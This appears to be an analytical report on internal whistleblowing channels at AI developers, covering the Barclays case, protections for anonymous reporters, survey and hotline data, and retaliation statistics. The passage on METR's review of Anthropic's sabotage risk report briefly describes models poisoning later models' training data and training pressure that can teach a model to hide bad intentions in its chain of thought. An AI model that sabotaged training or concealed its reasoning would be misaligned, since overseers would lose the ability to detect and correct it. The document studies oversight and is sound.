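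There are good reasons to let Security receive some reports. An engineer who sees a colleague copying model weights should call the people who can cut off access within minutes, and a compliance officer would only pass the message on. Security staff are also good at preserving evidence. The conflict is smaller for AI Safety Concerns, because OpenAI directs those to Compliance or the Integrity Line. It could return if the concern is that model weights are poorly protected, since the experts Compliance consults might come from Security.

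OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case. It could use that check to keep leak investigators away from reports on the same subject, but its policy does not define a conflict of interest.

### The Barclays letters

The chief executive of the British bank Barclays had security staff search for the author of an anonymous letter. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined him a total of £642,430 in 2018.

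According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), a board member received an unsigned letter on 21 June 2016 about a man the bank had hired. The writer, who claimed to be a shareholder, also criticised how the chief executive, James Staley, had dealt with concerns about the man at a previous employer. A second letter with similar complaints arrived three days later, apparently from inside the bank. WealthBriefing, summarising the findings of New York's financial regulator, reports that its writers signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the bank's Financial Institutions Group. If the signature was accurate, it narrowed the possible writers from the whole bank to one division.

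On 28 June, Staley told the bank's security team to find the author of the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues advised him not to, because Compliance might be treating the letter as whistleblowing, and the search stopped. On 8 July, Compliance told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley wrongly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and, without checking, ordered the search to resume.

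Staley left the second letter alone because he recognised that the bank's policy could protect an employee. The PRA considered this flawed because the letters made such similar allegations that finding one author might lead to the other. An anonymous report at an AI company carries the same risk if it repeats what someone wrote in Slack. Accounts differ on how far the search went. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reports that New York's regulator found that Staley sought the writer of both letters.

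Barclays' policy already prohibited identifying an anonymous whistleblower unless the bank's whistleblowing team found that the allegations were false and malicious. Staley believed the first letter was malicious, but he was a poor judge because part of it was about him. The regulators concluded that he had failed to act with due skill and care, but they did not find that he had lacked integrity.

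The rule helped by giving Compliance grounds to object, and the first search ended within about a day. The second search went ahead because Staley could give orders to Security without telling Compliance. An AI developer's chief executive could do the same after a complaint about a launch, and would have far better search tools than a bank had in 2016.

New York's regulator also fined the bank $15 million. The law firm Orrick (2018) describes changes the bank had already made, including procedures to avoid passing a complaint to the person it is about and to recognise whistleblowing that arrives outside the official channel. Recognising such reports matters at AI developers too. OpenAI's statement about metadata applies to its Integrity Line, so an employee who sends a director an unsigned letter cannot rely on it.

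In addition to the fine, British regulators required Barclays to report every year until the end of 2020 on any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. They also required named senior managers to vouch personally for its whistleblowing system. American AI developers have no comparable regulator that approves their executives and can fine them personally for this kind of failure.

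### Why developers monitor their staff

AI developers have strong reasons to keep detailed records. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Compton and Casiano (2026) report in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* that people used the room for confidential discussions of research and product plans. The Justice Department alleges, in a statement reposted by CFW (2026) in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, that security footage shows the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. These allegations have not been proven in court.

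Staff discussions need protection too. Reuters, citing The New York Times, reported that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. A company will struggle to detect similar intrusions if it cannot tell who has been reading such a forum.

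Some OpenAI insiders have wanted tighter access controls. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation in which five sources described concerns about access to the company's code, research documents and internal tools. Some of these concerns date from before ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

Restricting access to information can make anonymous reporters easier to identify. If a company cuts the number of people who can read a test result from 40 to eight, the result becomes harder to steal, but anyone who complains about it starts with a smaller group to hide in. Anthropic requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so someone who thinks the public version leaves out too much can say so anonymously with some confidence, provided they stick to what all 200 could know.

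Records can also help the person who reports. If the company logged which version the testers used, the engineer's claim about outdated tests is easy to confirm, and the engineer needs to supply fewer details. If someone deletes the old results after the complaint, a log may show who did it.

The security argument therefore supports collecting records, but it does not justify every use of them. In the recording-device incident, OpenAI was looking for someone who had hidden equipment in a room. It could investigate that, or a theft of model weights, while prohibiting staff from using the same cameras and logs to find out who wrote a safety report. Leaks are harder, because an employee who reports a danger internally may also have told a journalist. Investigators can still look for the journalist's source without using the internal report as evidence.

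### Safeguards that could protect reporters

A written ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters is the easiest protection to adopt, and OpenAI should restore the one it dropped. The new version should cover guessing who wrote a report from its contents, using AI tools to search for the writer, and requests from executives to identify them. It needs a narrow exception for cases such as when the writer threatens someone's life or appears to be holding stolen model weights. Barclays' exception for false and malicious reports is riskier, because people accused of wrongdoing often believe the accusation is both. Using any exception should require written approval from a board member whom the report does not accuse.

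The Barclays case also shows why a company must back up a ban with the way it organises its staff. The people who handle reports should not investigate leaks or answer to those who do, and leak investigators should have no access to the hotline's case files. Keeping the two groups separate is harder during fact-finding, when Compliance may need Security to retrieve a log. Compliance can then ask for more than it needs, because a request for every test run in March reveals much less about a report than a request for one engineer's file on one afternoon.

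A company can also log the searches its investigators make of staff messages and document records. Each entry would give the investigator's name and the reason for the search, and someone outside Security would review a sample. The same rule should apply to AI tools. An investigator might paste an anonymous report into one, so an auditor could check whether text from any hotline report appears in the prompts. The auditor would need access to the reports, and would usually find abuse only after it had happened. Still, a security chief is more likely to refuse an improper order if a director may later read a record of the search. Boards could receive an annual count of attempts to identify reporters, much as British regulators required of Barclays.

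An outside recipient could do more than today's hotlines, which mainly pass messages on. Suppose an independent expert received the engineer's report, removed the account of Tuesday's meeting, rewrote the rest and sent the company only the question of which version the testers used. The company would no longer have the meeting, or most of the clues in the writing, to identify the engineer by. The expert could release further details with the engineer's consent. This is probably the best way to keep a report's contents from identifying its author, though it is also the most expensive. The expert would need to understand the tests, handle secret material safely and work quickly enough for a launch, and rewriting could distort a technical point.

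Even with these measures, the evaluator would still be the only person who could have made the report. A confidential report to a named recipient may serve that person better than an anonymous one. An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. A signed report lets the employee prove that the recipient knew who made it, whereas an employee who reported anonymously would first have to prove that the company had identified them.

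## Whether employees use and trust the channels

Frontier AI developers do not publish how many concerns their staff report, how many of those concerns the companies confirm, or what later happens to the people who spoke up. The public evidence is one statement by Anthropic, some interviews with insiders, and a few disputes that reached the press. Other industries have much better data, though most of it comes from companies that sell hotlines.

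### Anthropic's one figure

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the only usage figure from an AI developer. METR, an outside evaluator, was checking Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage that could later contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about that argument or its supporting documents. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

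Sabotage here means harmful actions by the model itself, such as poisoning the training data of later models, so a complaint about outdated biological-weapons tests would not count. Anthropic could have given the same answer even if it had received twenty reports on other subjects.

To check what Anthropic told it, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers to its questions about the models. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is too few to confirm that nobody had filed a report, and an employee with a grievance might not volunteer on Slack.

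The review also found a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its safety report. No noncompliance report had prompted the correction, perhaps because nobody who knew about the training had noticed the problem, or perhaps because someone had mentioned it in a meeting instead.

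AIWI argues that regularly publishing figures on how often its channel is used would be a strong signal that Anthropic takes the channel seriously. The company already has to update its board quarterly on every noncompliance report, so it could publish an annual total with little extra work.

### AIWI's interviews and surveys

AIWI interviewed insiders from frontier AI companies, including former staff and contractors, and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system. Its research also suggests that some employees expect a report to achieve nothing, or suspect the channel is a trap. At least one former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took whistleblowing training. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

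These fears are plausible, but AIWI does not disclose how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it found them, or how large a "large share" is. It supports whistleblowers, so people with bad experiences have more reason to talk to it, and it chose quotations that help its campaign. The research shows that some insiders distrust their channels, but not how many.

Companies could easily answer the claim about training. If everyone has to take the course, a manager learns nothing from seeing a name on the attendance list. If the course is optional, the company could stop sending managers the list.

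The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed a newer, more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report but appears not to have published any results yet.

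Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to recruit through channels that give some indication of who is answering, ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI may mean different things by the two phrases, such as completion times and internet addresses, but employees worried about being identified would want to know which data it collects.

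Even good results will have limits, because respondents choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. This may encourage honest answers, but job applicants won't learn whether staff at Anthropic trust their channel more than staff at Meta do. A developer could find out more by inviting all its staff to take an independent survey and publishing the response rate.

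### What public disputes can show

In January 2026, OpenAI fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, summarising reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that she called the accusation of sexual discrimination "absolutely false". TechSpot gives the other side, that a male colleague had accused her and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No lawsuit or ruling appears to have followed.

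The timing fits both accounts. Even if retaliation were proven, it would reveal little about OpenAI's Integrity Line, because there is no public evidence that Beiermeister used it. Objecting to products was part of her job as the executive in charge of product policy, and she may have done so only in ordinary meetings. If OpenAI's account were proven instead, that would not show that other employees can object safely.

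Journalists also hear mainly about cases that go wrong. If an engineer reports an outdated test and the company quietly reruns it, there is no dispute to write about. To judge the channel, an outsider would need to know how many people used it and what happened to all of them. Employees don't have that information either, so a dismissal like Beiermeister's may discourage them from raising concerns, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

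AIWI's collection of case studies has the same problem. It follows six workers at frontier AI and large technology companies who raised concerns. AIWI found that in most cases the person spoke up internally first and usually went outside after that failed. People whose internal reports succeeded had no reason to go public, so a collection of public cases will nearly always make internal channels look bad. AIWI also found that in the past year, far more insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists than under their own names. This is weak evidence about internal channels, since nobody knows how many of the anonymous sources tried one first.

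Employees raise many concerns without using a hotline. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recounts how thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. At least a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024, Google dismissed more than 50 people after internal protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff spoke openly both times, but an employee deciding whether to speak up today would probably give more weight to the 2024 dismissals.

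Speaking up can also fail without anyone losing a job. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 allege that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's own integrity staff. A Meta spokesperson called this a flawed picture based on cherry-picked documents. If the allegation is true, the warnings reached Zuckerberg and he overruled them, so a better process for receiving concerns would not have helped.

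### Hotline data from other industries

Navex, which runs Anthropic's hotline, publishes the largest set of figures. Its database for 2025 covers 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary for corporate lawyers. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record and nearly 5 per cent more than in the previous two years.

At that rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year. Navex counts complaints of all kinds, so many of these would probably be about ordinary workplace problems, and the benchmark can't show how many AI safety reports to expect. But if the developer received only three reports in a year, across all subjects, its board should ask why.

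Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of cases at Safecall, another hotline provider, were anonymous, a share it describes as 9 per cent higher than in 2019. Web forms account for 71 per cent of reports. A web form makes it easier to withhold a name, so the growth in anonymity need not mean that people have become more afraid.

Companies confirm a little under half of the reports they investigate. Navex (2025) put the substantiation rate in North America at 42 per cent for publicly listed companies and 49 per cent for private ones. Navex's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) shows that the overall rate fell slightly in 2025 and investigations took longer. An unconfirmed report may still be true, because the investigator may have lacked evidence. Companies confirm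 anonymous reports less often than named ones (39 per cent against 50 per cent in the older Navex figures), but the gap is too small to justify ignoring anonymous reports.

Complaints of retaliation are much less likely to be substantiated. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, which uses Navex data, puts their median share of all reports at 3.08 per cent in 2024, up from 2.43 per cent in 2021. Companies substantiated only 18 per cent of them. Some people may mistake a fair but unwelcome decision for revenge, but retaliation is also hard to prove when a manager can point to another reason and the company is investigating its own managers. The 18 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often retaliation happens. The 3 per cent figure is also a poor measure, because people who have already suffered for one report may not file another.

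### Whether more reports are a good sign

The best evidence that internal reporting helps companies is still the George Washington University study that AIWI cites. In that study, firms with more internal reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits.

Firms with more reports had fewer fines. If the number of reports mainly reflected how much wrongdoing a firm had, those firms should have had more fines. The result suggests that the number depends a good deal on how willing people are to speak, so a hotline that gets many reports may be a better sign than one that gets none.

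The reports may not have prevented the fines, because good management could explain both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find firms that gained a better channel for reasons unrelated to their management, and compare their later fines with those of similar firms that did not gain one.

The result also applies only loosely to AI safety, because fines and lawsuits mostly follow broken laws or harm that has already happened. If an evaluator's warning leads a company to delay a dangerous model that breaks no rule, the benefit won't appear in a count of fines.

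### The warning about internal reporting

AIWI says the National Whistleblower Center advises against internal channels because, in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the victim had first reported internally. Elsewhere, AIWI cites a figure of over 90 per cent from Kohn and colleagues.

Neither number means much without the base rate, which is the share of all reporters who start internally. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation, including 95 who reported internally first. If 750 of the 1,000 started internally, 95 of those 750 suffered retaliation (12.7 per cent), compared with 5 of the 250 who started outside (2 per cent). Starting internally would be about six times as risky.

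Now suppose 970 started internally. Their risk is 9.8 per cent (95 out of 970), while the risk for the other 30 is 16.7 per cent (5 out of 30). Starting internally would then be only about 0.6 times as risky as starting outside, although the 95 per cent has not changed. If *p* is the share who start internally, the general formula is:

relative risk = (0.95 ÷ *p*) ÷ (0.05 ÷ (1 − *p*))

The two risks are equal when *p* is also 95 per cent.

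The best base rate AIWI offers is that 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. The share among all people who report concerns is almost certainly higher, because this figure leaves out everyone who told only their employer.

A rough correction is to assume that a quarter of the people who ever report externally start there, as the SEC figure implies. The share of all reporters who start internally then depends on how many ever report externally. If 20 per cent do, 5 per cent of all reporters start externally and the other 95 per cent start internally.

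| Share of reporters who ever go outside | Share who start internally | Relative risk of starting internally, using the 95% figure | Using a 90% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 90% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12% | 97% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Reporting internally first is therefore the riskier choice only if more than one in five reporters eventually go outside the company, or more than two in five on the lower figure. AIWI cites no estimate of that share. It may well be small, since Navex alone counted 2.37 million internal reports in a year. But many of those were presumably complaints that no regulator would handle, so they tell us little about people who report lawbreaking. People who win SEC awards may also differ from others who go outside the company.

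The retaliation figure also has problems. Someone who tells a manager, then the SEC, and then loses their job counts as having reported internally first, even if the report to the SEC provoked the dismissal. Someone who goes straight to a regulator in secret may escape retaliation because the employer never finds out. That would be a real advantage of external reporting, but it might disappear if the employer guessed who had made the report.

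The statistic therefore can't show that internal reporting is several times more dangerous, or that it is safe. Gaps in the law justify AIWI's advice to see a lawyer first, even without the statistic.

Better numbers for AI may become available once California's attorney general begins the annual reports that SB 53 requires. If developers also published counts of internal reports, outsiders could begin to estimate how often employees across the industry raise concerns this way.

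### What a low number of reports could mean

A developer's published total of safety reports doesn't show how many employees noticed a serious problem but didn't report it. Suppose ten employees at one developer and 80 at another notice a serious problem in a year, and eight at each report it. Both developers would publish the same total, but the second would have missed 72 warnings.

Three questions in an anonymous staff survey could show whether employees see few serious safety problems or see them and don't report them. Did you see a serious safety problem this year? Did you report it to anyone? If not, why not? The second question should count conversations with managers and messages on Slack, because employees who freely raise problems in the open may have little need for a hotline.

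AIWI wants companies to publish survey evidence of this kind, along with the share of employees reporting concerns who later leave. Navex's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) tracks other useful measures, including how long people wait before reporting an incident and follow-up on anonymous reports.

| Measure | If there are few problems | If there is little trust |
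|---|---|---|
| Staff who saw a serious problem and told nobody | Few | Many |
| Problems that auditors or outsiders find first | Few | Many |
| Delay between an incident and a report | Short | Long |
| Anonymous reporters who answer follow-up questions | Most | Few |
| Reporters who leave within a year | About the normal rate | Well above it |

Some of these measures can mislead. A long delay may mean that a problem was hard to spot, and anonymous reporters may fail to answer questions because they lost their password. Departure rates mean little at a company with three reporters a year, and publishing them could identify someone. The first two rows are the most useful because they capture problems that nobody reported.

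The second row also allows a rough estimate of how many problems go unreported. Suppose investigators confirm 12 staff reports, each about a different problem, and a separate audit finds ten problems, four of which are among those 12. If staff report all problems at the same rate as those the audit found, 40 per cent, the 12 confirmed reports represent about 30 problems in total (12 ÷ 0.4). The estimate fails if auditors and staff notice different things. For example, auditors are good at finding missing paperwork, while staff are more likely to know that a test was too easy.

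Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the RSP about once a year. For each shortfall, the reviewer could record whether an employee had raised it first, in a report or elsewhere. Anthropic would need to publish only two numbers: the number of shortfalls found and the number that employees had already raised.
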